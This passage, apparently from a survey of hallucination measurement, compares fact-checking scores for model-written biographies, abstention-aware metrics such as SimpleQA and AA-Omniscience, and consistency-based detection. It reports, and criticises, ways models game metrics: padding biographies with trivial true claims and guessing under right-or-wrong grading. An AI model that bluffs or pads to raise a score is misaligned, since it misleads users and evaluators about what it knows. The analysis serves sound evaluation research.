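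Amatya and colleagues later checked the same biographies against both web search and the person's Wikipedia page. For the untrained Llama model, web results supported 12.0 claims per biography and Wikipedia only 5.5, which lowered precision from 35 to 14 percent. Some of this gap may come from the Wikipedia check itself, because the program compared each claim with 25-word extracts and could easily have missed supporting text elsewhere on the page. An error rate based on one Wikipedia page is therefore best read as an upper estimate. Changing the source also changed the ranking of the five training methods.

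Zhao, Liu and colleagues combined the two sources in a method called BAFE. It checks each claim against Wikipedia first and sends only the unsupported ones to a single Google search. They compared three methods with the majority verdict of human checkers, who could use the whole internet, on 786 claims from biographies:

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per text | Minutes per text |
|---|---|---|---|
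| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

The comparison comes from BAFE's developers, so an independent test would be welcome. SAFE's figure also depends on the people it is compared with. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that in the original evaluation SAFE agreed with paid crowd workers on only 72 percent of claims, but was judged correct in 76 of 100 disagreements that the researchers sampled.

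Web search doesn't remove the problem, because a search may find no evidence for a true claim. VeriScore, a 2024 method that checks only verifiable claims, can sort them into supported, contradictory and inconclusive, and *DeepFact* (2026) adopts these labels. In Brenner's biography, the birth year would be contradictory and the thesis inconclusive. Separating these two labels would improve the measurement of hallucination, since a contradicted claim is much stronger evidence of invention than an unconfirmed one. But *DeepFact* combines contradictory and inconclusive claims again in its final scores.

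Two members of Amatya's team labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, their labels matched 97 percent of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65 percent of its rejections. VeriScore therefore probably underestimates models' accuracy.

### Two people merged into one

A biography can be false even if every claim in it is true of somebody. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. A Llama model wrote a biography that combined the swimmer's birth year, 1936, with the football figure's death year, 1970. One of the two men's Wikipedia pages supports each claim, so a checker that uses both pages gives the biography a score of 100 percent.

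Chiang and Lee's fix, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. If the swimmer's page fits best, the 1970 death counts as an error.

They tested this on names that several people share, and human checkers scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

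| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 |

The corrected score reverses the ranking of Tulu and Llama. Llama tended to copy sentences from its sources, which kept individual claims accurate, but it was worse than Tulu at keeping different people's facts separate. Model size helped little, as Llama 2 70B scored at most 2.4 points higher than the 13B version on D-FActScore in a larger automated test.

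All these models were given Wikipedia passages, so the figures don't show how often models merge people when they write from memory, but the scoring would have the same flaw. The standard automated FActScore partly avoids it by searching only the named person's page, but a tester who switches to web search to confirm more true claims reintroduces it. The simplest fix is to leave shared names out of the sample or add a profession to the request.

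### Padding with trivial claims

A model can raise its precision by adding statements that are almost certain to be true. Adding ten of these to Brenner's biography ("Brenner was a person", "Brenner worked in science") means that Wikipedia supports 16 of 20 claims instead of 6 of 10. Precision rises from 60 to 80 percent, and F1@20 rises from 0.4 to 0.8 because the added claims also count as coverage. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *CORE* that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could easily exceed 80 percent precision without providing any substantial knowledge.

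Their repair filters the claims before anyone checks them. It starts with a list of trivial statements that hold for nearly everybody in the sample, such as "this person exists". Each claim c from the biography then gets a weight according to how surprising it is, given that list:

w(c) = −log P(c | trivial statements)

A claim that follows from the list has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. The program then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight such that no selected claim implies another. If a text says that Michael Collins was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he held that post on Apollo 11, the program can select only one of these three claims. Subtracting a small amount from every weight removes the trivial claims.

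Researchers disagree about whether ordinary biographies need such a filter. Zhao, Liu and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the responses they examined. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36 to 46 percent of biographies from the untrained Llama model and the four retrained versions that still wrote at length. Both may be right, because GPT-4o had information about most of the people it wrote about and the small Llama models often didn't. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one Llama model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do in general. This partial refusal earned 0.93 out of 1 on a training reward based on precision.

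When Amatya and colleagues used a filter to remove irrelevant claims, precision on biographies fell by 4 to 7 points for the models that wrote at length. The true effect is probably smaller, because where the two human checkers agreed on a label, they confirmed only 55 percent of the claims that the filter had marked irrelevant.

### Errors in splitting the text

The way a biography is split into claims determines the denominator of its score. If the splitter had turned "She received her doctorate in 1899" into one claim about the doctorate and another about the year, Brenner's biography would have scored 7 out of 11, or 64 percent. When human checkers reviewed InstructGPT's output for Min and colleagues, they divided claims further in 18 percent of cases and merged them in 34 percent.

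The splitter can also give different results on the same text. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. Some lists contained bare song titles, which are not claims, and others included the same statement twice in slightly different words. A small difference between two models' scores could easily come from the splitting.

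Claims may also lose their context, a problem SAFE's rewriting step addresses. The later methods DnDScore and VeriFact, which *ElementCheck* (2026) uses for comparison, develop this idea and add missing context to claims before checking them.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Hallu Entity*, instead marked errors in the original text. They took 157 ChatGPT biographies with claims already labeled true or false, had GPT-4o transfer the labels to the words and phrases responsible, and corrected the results by hand. In "an American actor born on December 18, 1949", for example, "American" is right and the date is wrong. This produced 18,785 labeled words and phrases, of which 15 percent were hallucinated.

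That 15 percent is far lower than the roughly 42 percent of claims that lacked support or were irrelevant in ChatGPT's biographies (a FActScore of 58 percent), mostly because the denominators differ. An average biography in the labeled set has 120 words and phrases, so 15 percent is 18 errors. In Min and colleagues' data, ChatGPT wrote about 35 claims per biography, and 42 percent of those is between 14 and 15. The number of errors is similar, but the rate differs almost threefold because *Hallu Entity* also counts many ordinary words that are hard to get wrong, so a published hallucination rate needs to state its unit.

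The labels also show that errors were more common late in a sentence. Of the last six words, 36 percent were hallucinated, compared with 9 percent of the first six. This fits the usual order of biographical sentences, which start with the name and end with a date or place. Numbers were wrong 36 percent of the time. People's names were wrong 13 percent of the time, perhaps less often because the request supplied the main name.

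Yeh and colleagues also tried to find the errors without a reference source, using the probabilities that 17 models assigned to the words, but this worked poorly. The F1 score was only about 0.2 for biographies with few errors. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are real errors with the share of real errors that were flagged. Larger models were not clearly better at finding errors this way.

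### A researcher checks his own biography

The surest way to check claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover is to ask the person the biography describes. For *MonperrusBench*, Martin Monperrus (2026) asked models for a biography of himself and marked the errors. He is a software researcher with a limited public profile and no known namesakes, so the test also avoids biographies that mix up people with the same name. He queried the 33 models in his table between April 2025 and February 2026. He sent each model the same short request and, where possible, set the model to give its most predictable answer, so the test doesn't measure how much a model's biographies vary between attempts.

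Thirteen models made no errors, among them GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro made four, Grok 4 made nine, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. Many of the invented details would have seemed plausible to someone who didn't know him. Models gave him the wrong birth year (1978 instead of 1981), doctorates from Lille and Bordeaux instead of Rennes, and theses on genetic algorithms or debugging instead of model-driven software engineering.

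Monperrus then tested whether models could do the checking. He gave five model judges each biography along with a list of all the false statements he had found, and asked which ones the text contained. Precision here is the share of reported errors that were real, and recall is the share of real errors that were reported.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
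| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The best judge is good enough for rough counts, but its task was easier than fact-checking because it only had to match a text against a list of known errors. If a new model's biography of Monperrus included a false award that wasn't on the list, the judge wouldn't count it until he added it.

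The error counts themselves are hard to compare. The longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest, and a longer text has more room for mistakes. Suppose three models answer the same request:

| Model | Claims | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| B | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| C | none, it declines | 0 | not defined |

A ranking by number of errors puts C first and B last, although B is more accurate than A and C provided nothing. A similar effect probably influenced the real results. GPT-5 nano gave the shortest reply and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b gave the longest and made the most. Monperrus lists six of the 13 models without errors among those that wrote in the first person, in phrases such as "I don't have", which suggests that at least some of them partly declined to answer. He doesn't report how many correct facts each model gave, so readers can't tell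 from his table whether a model avoided errors through knowledge or caution.

For the same reason, the table is weak evidence about the effect of model size. Monperrus suspects that smaller models invent specific details more often, but says this needs further study. His counts don't clearly support that, since GPT-4o mini made no errors and GPT-4o made two. The test covered one person, with one reply per model and no count of the claims in each reply, so a difference of two errors could come from reply length alone.

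## Scoring short questions when a model may decline to answer

Each reply to a short question gets a single grade, so testers do not have to split it into claims. However, testers convert the grades into a rate in different ways, so the same replies can give a "hallucination rate" of 30, 40 or 50 percent.

### Four rates from one set of replies

Suppose a tester asks Model A 100 questions about minor chemists. The model gives 40 correct answers, 5 partly correct ones and 30 wrong ones, and it abstains on the other 25.

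| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Error rate | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 40 / (40 + 5 + 30) | 53% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 30 / (5 + 30 + 25) | 50% |

The error rate estimates how often the model will give a false answer to questions like these. The conditional hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right and measures how often it gives a false answer to the rest. In OpenAI's article, Kalai and colleagues treat the error rate as the rate of hallucination, while Jackson and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the conditional rate. Bang and colleagues use the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which for Model A is 30 out of 75, or 40 percent.

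A simple formula links two of these measures to accuracy:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

For Model A, the error rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A model can therefore lower its error rate by learning more answers or by guessing less often when it doesn't know the answer.

Now suppose Model B gets 10 of the same questions right and 36 wrong, and abstains on the other 54.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
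|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 10% |
| Error rate | 30% | 36% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 53% | 22% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 50% | 40% |

Model A has the lower error rate, but Model B has the lower conditional rate. Model A failed to give the right answer 60 times and gave a wrong answer in 30 of those cases (50%), while Model B failed 90 times and gave a wrong answer in 36 (40%). Model A is the better choice for someone who wants answers about chemists, but Model B guesses less often when it lacks a fact, which is what the conditional rate measures.

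However, the conditional rate can rise even when a model makes no more false statements. Suppose Model A learns the answers to ten questions on which it used to abstain. It now has 50 correct answers and still has 30 wrong ones, so its conditional rate rises from 50 to 60 percent. The rate also becomes less precise as accuracy rises, because fewer questions remain in the denominator. At 95 percent accuracy, a test of 100 questions leaves only five. It is therefore safest to read the conditional rate together with the error rate.

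### SimpleQA and PersonQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA contains 4,326 short questions written by people. Each had to have a single answer that would not change over time. A second person answered every question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed. The writers looked for questions that OpenAI's own models sometimes got wrong, so error rates on SimpleQA are probably higher than they would be on everyday questions.

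SimpleQA gives the model only the question, with no advice about abstaining. A judge model compares the reply with the answer key and gives one of three grades. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even if the model hedges. Anything else counts as not attempted. If the right answer is 1871, "perhaps 1868, but I'm not sure" is incorrect, and "in the early 1870s" is not attempted. The abstention rate can therefore include replies that were true but too vague to be graded correct.

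PersonQA, another OpenAI test, is closer to the biographical questions in earlier sections. OpenAI describes it as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, and reports an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model. OpenAI has not released the questions, so outsiders can't check how famous the people are or which facts the questions cover.

The denominator of PersonQA's hallucination rate is unclear. OpenAI may have divided wrong answers by all questions or only by attempted ones. The first two columns below give the figures from OpenAI's documentation for o3 and o4-mini (2025), and the other two give the conditional rate calculated under each assumption.

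| Model | Accuracy | Published hallucination rate | Conditional rate, if divided by all questions | Conditional rate, if divided by attempted ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 30% | 17% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 80% | 71% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 75% | 52% |

The denominator is probably all questions, since OpenAI's article treats SimpleQA that way. o3 looks better than o4-mini by the published rate, but it has the higher conditional rate on either reading. The order seen in the invented numbers for Models A and B therefore also occurs in real models.

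### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report only accuracy. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has a probability q of being right, a guess earns q points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

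Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are their figures, and the last two are calculated from those.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 46% | 24% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. It attempted 51 more questions out of every 100 but got only two more right. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing, but the results are consistent with o4-mini guessing often and usually being wrong.

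Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a judge model rate replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions the judge may still score an honest "I don't know" below a passable reply that contains a made-up claim. Judge models also sometimes accept wrong answers, which slightly raises the expected score from bluffing.

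Kalai and colleagues conclude that new hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. A model that never hallucinates would score lower on most of these leaderboards than an otherwise identical model that guesses whenever it is unsure.

The proof concerns the best strategy for maximizing a score. Neither it nor the benchmark survey measures how strongly developers pursue these scores. OpenAI did release gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored two points lower on accuracy than the older o4-mini. The argument is therefore more persuasive as a criticism of accuracy-only leaderboards than as a full account of why models guess.

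### A penalty for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Suppose a wrong answer costs λ points, a correct one earns one point, and abstaining earns zero. A model with probability q of being right can expect

q − (1 − q)λ

points from answering. This is more than zero only if

q > λ / (1 + λ)

A tester who wants the model to answer only above some confidence t can set the right-hand side equal to t and solve for the penalty:

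λ = t / (1 − t)

The table shows the penalty for several thresholds, along with the average score from answering a question at 60 percent confidence.

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty | Average score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. At a threshold of 0.5 the model should still answer, but at 0.75 it should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which is a slip, since 0.75 / 0.25 is 3.)

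SimpleQA's own combined score, called the F-score, also discourages some guessing, though only weakly. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, which works out to

F = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

Answering one more question, with probability q of being correct, adds one to the denominator of the score F and, on average, 2q to the numerator. This raises the score when q is greater than F/2. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, F is about 0.30, so any guess with more than a 15 percent chance of being correct would raise its score on average. The threshold cannot exceed 50 percent, and it is lowest for the models with the least factual knowledge.

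### How AA-Omniscience scores a reply

Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience around a fixed penalty. The original version, released in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. It then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one source, and used other models' results to keep the set difficult. For example, it revised a question about "which case" dealt with a point of contract law to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020, and removed a question about when some Python documentation was last changed. The researchers acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 could favor models from the same family.

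Unlike SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience invites the model to abstain by telling it that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model then gives the reply one of the four grades described earlier. The judge can be strict. If the reference answer is software version "1.5.0", a reply of "1.5" is incorrect. It can also be lenient toward doubt. In one example from the judge's instructions, the model says it isn't aware who proposed a thought experiment, then names two philosophers who might have, and the reply is graded as not attempted. A hedged answer may therefore avoid the penalty if the model states outright that it doesn't know.

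With c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstained answers, the formulas are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

conditional hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. Model A would score 10 and Model B −26. Because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, the implied confidence threshold for answering is 50 percent.

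Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero. The table shows four of the 36. The accuracy and conditional rates come from Jackson and colleagues. The error rates and the index values for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku are calculated from their rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Error rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | about 31% | 4.8 |
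| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5 ties for first on accuracy but comes last of these four on the index, behind Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered fewer than half as many questions correctly. These error rates don't show how often the models are wrong in ordinary use, because Jackson and colleagues selected hard questions.

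### The December 2026 figures for Claude Fable 5.2

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 and renamed the index the net score. According to Artificial Analysis, the new version has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics. The company removed the 600 original questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones, and added new ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1, and results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

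In December 2026 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, first on both accuracy (79 percent) and net score (67). These two figures are enough to estimate the others. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so

error rate ≈ 79 − 67 = 12%

conditional hallucination rate ≈ 12 / (100 − 79) = 12 / 21 ≈ 57%

The 57 percent is calculated from rounded figures, so the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 percent. Either way, Fable 5.2 seldom gives a wrong answer on this test, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it is wrong more often than it abstains or gives a partly correct answer. The lowest conditional rate that Artificial Analysis lists is 4 percent, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest at 8 percent, which shows that a model can have a low conditional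 rate without knowing much.

Fable 5.2's score may include answers from another Claude model. Artificial Analysis tests Fable 5.2 with a "fallback" setting, which lets Anthropic's system pass requests flagged by its safety filters to a different Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8 percent of tasks across all its benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

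Earlier Claude releases show why it helps to report several rates. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but that its conditional rate was 14 points higher, at 50 percent. The company attributed the rise to Opus 5 answering more often when uncertain. Newly learned answers can also raise the conditional rate, as they did for Model A. But since Opus 5 was less accurate than Fable 5, which scored 65.4 percent, they could explain at most about half of this rise. The company's explanation therefore probably accounts for a good part of it.

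### Which penalty is right?

A model that abstained from every question would score zero on the Omniscience Index. At launch, that score would have ranked fourth out of 36, ahead of GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that no model did this. The lowest attempt rate was 42 percent, and the next lowest was 65 percent.

They suggest that a later version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of zero, and beat the model that answered nothing. But this would lower the confidence threshold for answering from one-half to one-third, so more guesses would become worthwhile.

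Changing the penalty also changes the ranking. Applied to the launch figures above, different penalties give roughly these scores:

| Model | No penalty | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 19 | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 5 | −6 | −50 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

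Among the four real models, Claude 4.5 Haiku ranks last with no penalty for wrong answers and first with a penalty of 3, though the silent model outscores all four at that penalty. These scores are only recalculations. Nobody told the models that they would lose three points for a wrong answer, and they might have abstained more often if they had known.

If the tester also publishes accuracy, a model that declines every question is easy to spot because its accuracy is zero. Artificial Analysis now includes both measures in its overall Intelligence Index, with accuracy on AA-Omniscience counting for 10 percent and one minus the conditional hallucination rate counting for 5 percent. A model that declined every question would still receive the full 5 percent. Answering more questions correctly can also lower the combined score. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered 30 questions on which it had abstained,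 its accuracy would rise from 79 to 80 percent and its conditional rate from about 57 to 60 percent. Its contribution to the Intelligence Index would fall from about 10.04 to 10.00 points, even though it made no more errors. A score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones would rise in this case.

A harder objection is that the right penalty depends on what the answers are for. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the original version of AA-Omniscience:

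| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Error rate (calculated) | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Index (calculated) | 43.4 | 43.4 |

Fable 5.1 gave about two more correct answers and about two more wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5, so the two models have equal scores on the index. A historian who wants leads to check in an archive would probably prefer Fable 5.1, because a false lead wastes only a little time. An editor who plans to print a birth date in an obituary without checking it would prefer Fable 5. Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1, and Fable 5 does if it is above 1.

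Researchers also disagree about which kinds of task should penalize wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues argue that models should never make up facts, but that unsuccessful attempts can be useful in other work, such as writing new software features. Kalai and colleagues would add penalties to programming tests too, including SWE-bench. The two groups agree about factual recall, where the case for some penalty is strong because a user who can't recognize a false birth date gains nothing from a model's attempt.

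Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, which varies with the question, the application and the users. They therefore propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. These values can then be somewhat arbitrary, because every model is given the rule and a single model could be the best at every threshold. If the instructions don't give a threshold, developers have to guess how cautious the tester wants the model to be. AA-Omniscience falls short of this proposal because its instructions discourage wrong answers without stating the penalty. A model that follows them by abstaining at 60 percent confidence scores lower on average than it would by answering.

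A tester could also measure caution directly by asking the same questions with stated thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent and checking whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, a form of confidence calibration that doesn't require the model to report a probability. At a threshold of 90 percent, at least nine in ten of the answers it gives should be correct.

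## Asking for the same detail many times

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A person has only one birthday, so a tester who didn't know the right date could still tell that at least two of the answers were wrong. Repeating a question can therefore expose guessing without an answer key, but it can't confirm that an answer is right.

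### Why guesses scatter

At each step of a reply, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program running the model turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. This random choice, called sampling, is why the same request can bring different replies. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the program favors likely tokens:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

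Here zᵢ is the score of token i. At T = 1 the program uses the model's probabilities, and at T = 0 it always takes the most likely token. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent to three birth years, each treated as one token. At T = 0.5 these become 66, 24 and 11 percent. The answers now agree more often even though the model has not changed, so answer frequencies are comparable only at the same temperature.

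*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why a model's answers vary when it hasn't learned a fact. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model puts most of its probability on "footballer", because Messi appears so often in training text. After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions. Similarly, a model asked repeatedly for someone's birthday tends to give the same date if it has learned it, and otherwise could give almost any date. The difference is smaller for questions with few plausible answers, such as which country someone was born in, because guesses will often agree by chance.

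Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical replies. *Place Matters* (2025), a study of legal questions, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave different replies to identical requests at that setting. Each repeat should start a new conversation, because otherwise the model can copy its earlier answer.

### Ten answers from each model

Suppose a tester asks two models ten times for the birth year of Ada Brenner, the invented chemist, who was born in 1871.

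| Model | Answers | Share of commonest answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1871 seven times, 1868 twice, 1873 once | 70% | 1.16 bits |
| Y | 1868 twice, eight other years once each | 20% | 3.12 bits |

Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. If pᵢ is the share of replies that give answer i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For Model X this is 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33, or about 1.16 bits. The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0 bits when all are identical to 3.32 bits when all are different. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common answers that would be just as spread out, which is easier to interpret. This number is 2.2 for Model X and 8.7 for Model Y.

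Entropy can distinguish sets of replies in which the most common answer has the same share. If a model replies 1871 five times and 1868 five times, that share is 50 percent and the entropy is 1 bit. If it replies 1871 five times and gives five different years in the other replies, the share is still 50 percent, but the entropy is 2.16 bits. Some testers use a simple cut-off instead. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) counts a model as consistent on a multiple-choice question if at least nine of ten answers match, and neither X nor Y would pass.

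The number of repeats also limits how much entropy a test can measure. A model that picked evenly among 365 birthdays would have a true entropy of 8.5 bits, but the entropy measured from ten answers cannot exceed 3.32 bits. Tests range from eight replies per question in WikiProfile to 100 or more, so their entropies are not directly comparable.

Suppose a third model, Z, answers 1868 all ten times. Its most common answer has a share of 100 percent and its entropy is zero, so it looks more certain than Model X, but it is always wrong. This could happen if the model had learned the year from a misprint. Neither calculation uses the correct answer, so both give Model Z the same result as a model that always gives the right date.

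### Comparing repeated biographies

SelfCheckGPT applies the same idea to longer texts. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, at temperature 0. They took the subjects from the longest fifth of a set of Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure subjects. Human annotators then labeled the 1,908 sentences and found 27 percent accurate, 33 percent partly wrong and 40 percent entirely wrong.

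For each subject, GPT-3 generated 20 more passages at temperature 1. In the most accurate version of the method, a judge model checks whether each new passage supports each sentence of the original. An answer of "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. A sentence's score is the average over the 20 passages, so a sentence with 17 "no" answers and 3 "yes" answers scores 0.85. A passage's score is the average over its sentences.

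These passage scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human labels. Scores based on the probabilities GPT-3 gave to its own words reached at most 0.58. Using four new passages instead of 20 still gave 0.76, so much of the benefit came from the first few repeats. When the judge read the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead, the correlation rose to 0.86, so repetition was a good but incomplete substitute for a reference source.

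One weakness of the method is that it partly measures which details a model includes, because a passage that omits a detail counts as not supporting it. If a model can recall when Brenner received her doctorate but mentions the year in only five passages out of 20, the sentence scores 0.75 and looks invented.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Direct questions avoid the problem of omitted details, but the answers may still differ in wording. A program that compared only the strings would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as disagreeing, even though they mean the same thing.

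Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model makes this judgment with the question in view, so that "Paris" can imply "The capital of France is Paris".
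3. Calculate the entropy of the groups instead of the entropy of the exact wordings.

The full version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group. A simpler version counts the answers, as in the table for Models X and Y, and works about as well. It can therefore be used with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

The grouping can go wrong with dates. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. Because the year alone doesn't imply the full date, the program put the replies in two groups and flagged the answer as a likely invention, although all three replies were correct. A tester can avoid this by asking for a fixed format, such as the year only.

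Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, four of them factual and one of mathematical word problems. They measured success with the AUROC, which is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and entropy without the grouping averaged 0.69. A score of 0.79 is useful for ranking answers by risk, but far from reliable enough for grading them.

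The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They checked its 150 claims by hand and found 45 wrong. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each one three times. For each question, the researchers calculated the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions.

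One claim is that Brenner received her doctorate in 1899. If GPT-4 answered "When did she receive her doctorate?" with 1899, 1897 and 1902, these three answers and the original claim would form groups of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. Checking all 150 claims this way takes 2,700 new answers.

Semantic entropy detected wrong claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also beat a version in which GPT-4 was shown the repeated answers first, although that version did slightly better once the researchers discarded the most suspicious fifth of the claims. The test covered only 21 people and 45 wrong claims, so small differences between the methods mean little. The researchers found that poorly targeted questions caused most of the method's mistakes.

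Farquhar and colleagues look for confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so rerunning the same request can change them. Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that persist however the tester words the question. A model that gives the same wrong birth year in response to every request and every rewording could be confabulating by Kim and colleagues' definition but not by Farquhar and colleagues'.

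### The same wrong answer every time

Model Z's behavior is common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly at temperature 0 and asked each one 15 more times at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

They counted such errors in Qwen models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion, on trivia and science questions. Scattered errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. A tester who estimated hallucination from scatter alone would miss more of that share and overestimate the benefit of size. The low temperature probably raised the number of self-consistent errors, but every model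 used the same setting.

In four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers were scattered, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. It can do worse than chance because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers have slightly more.

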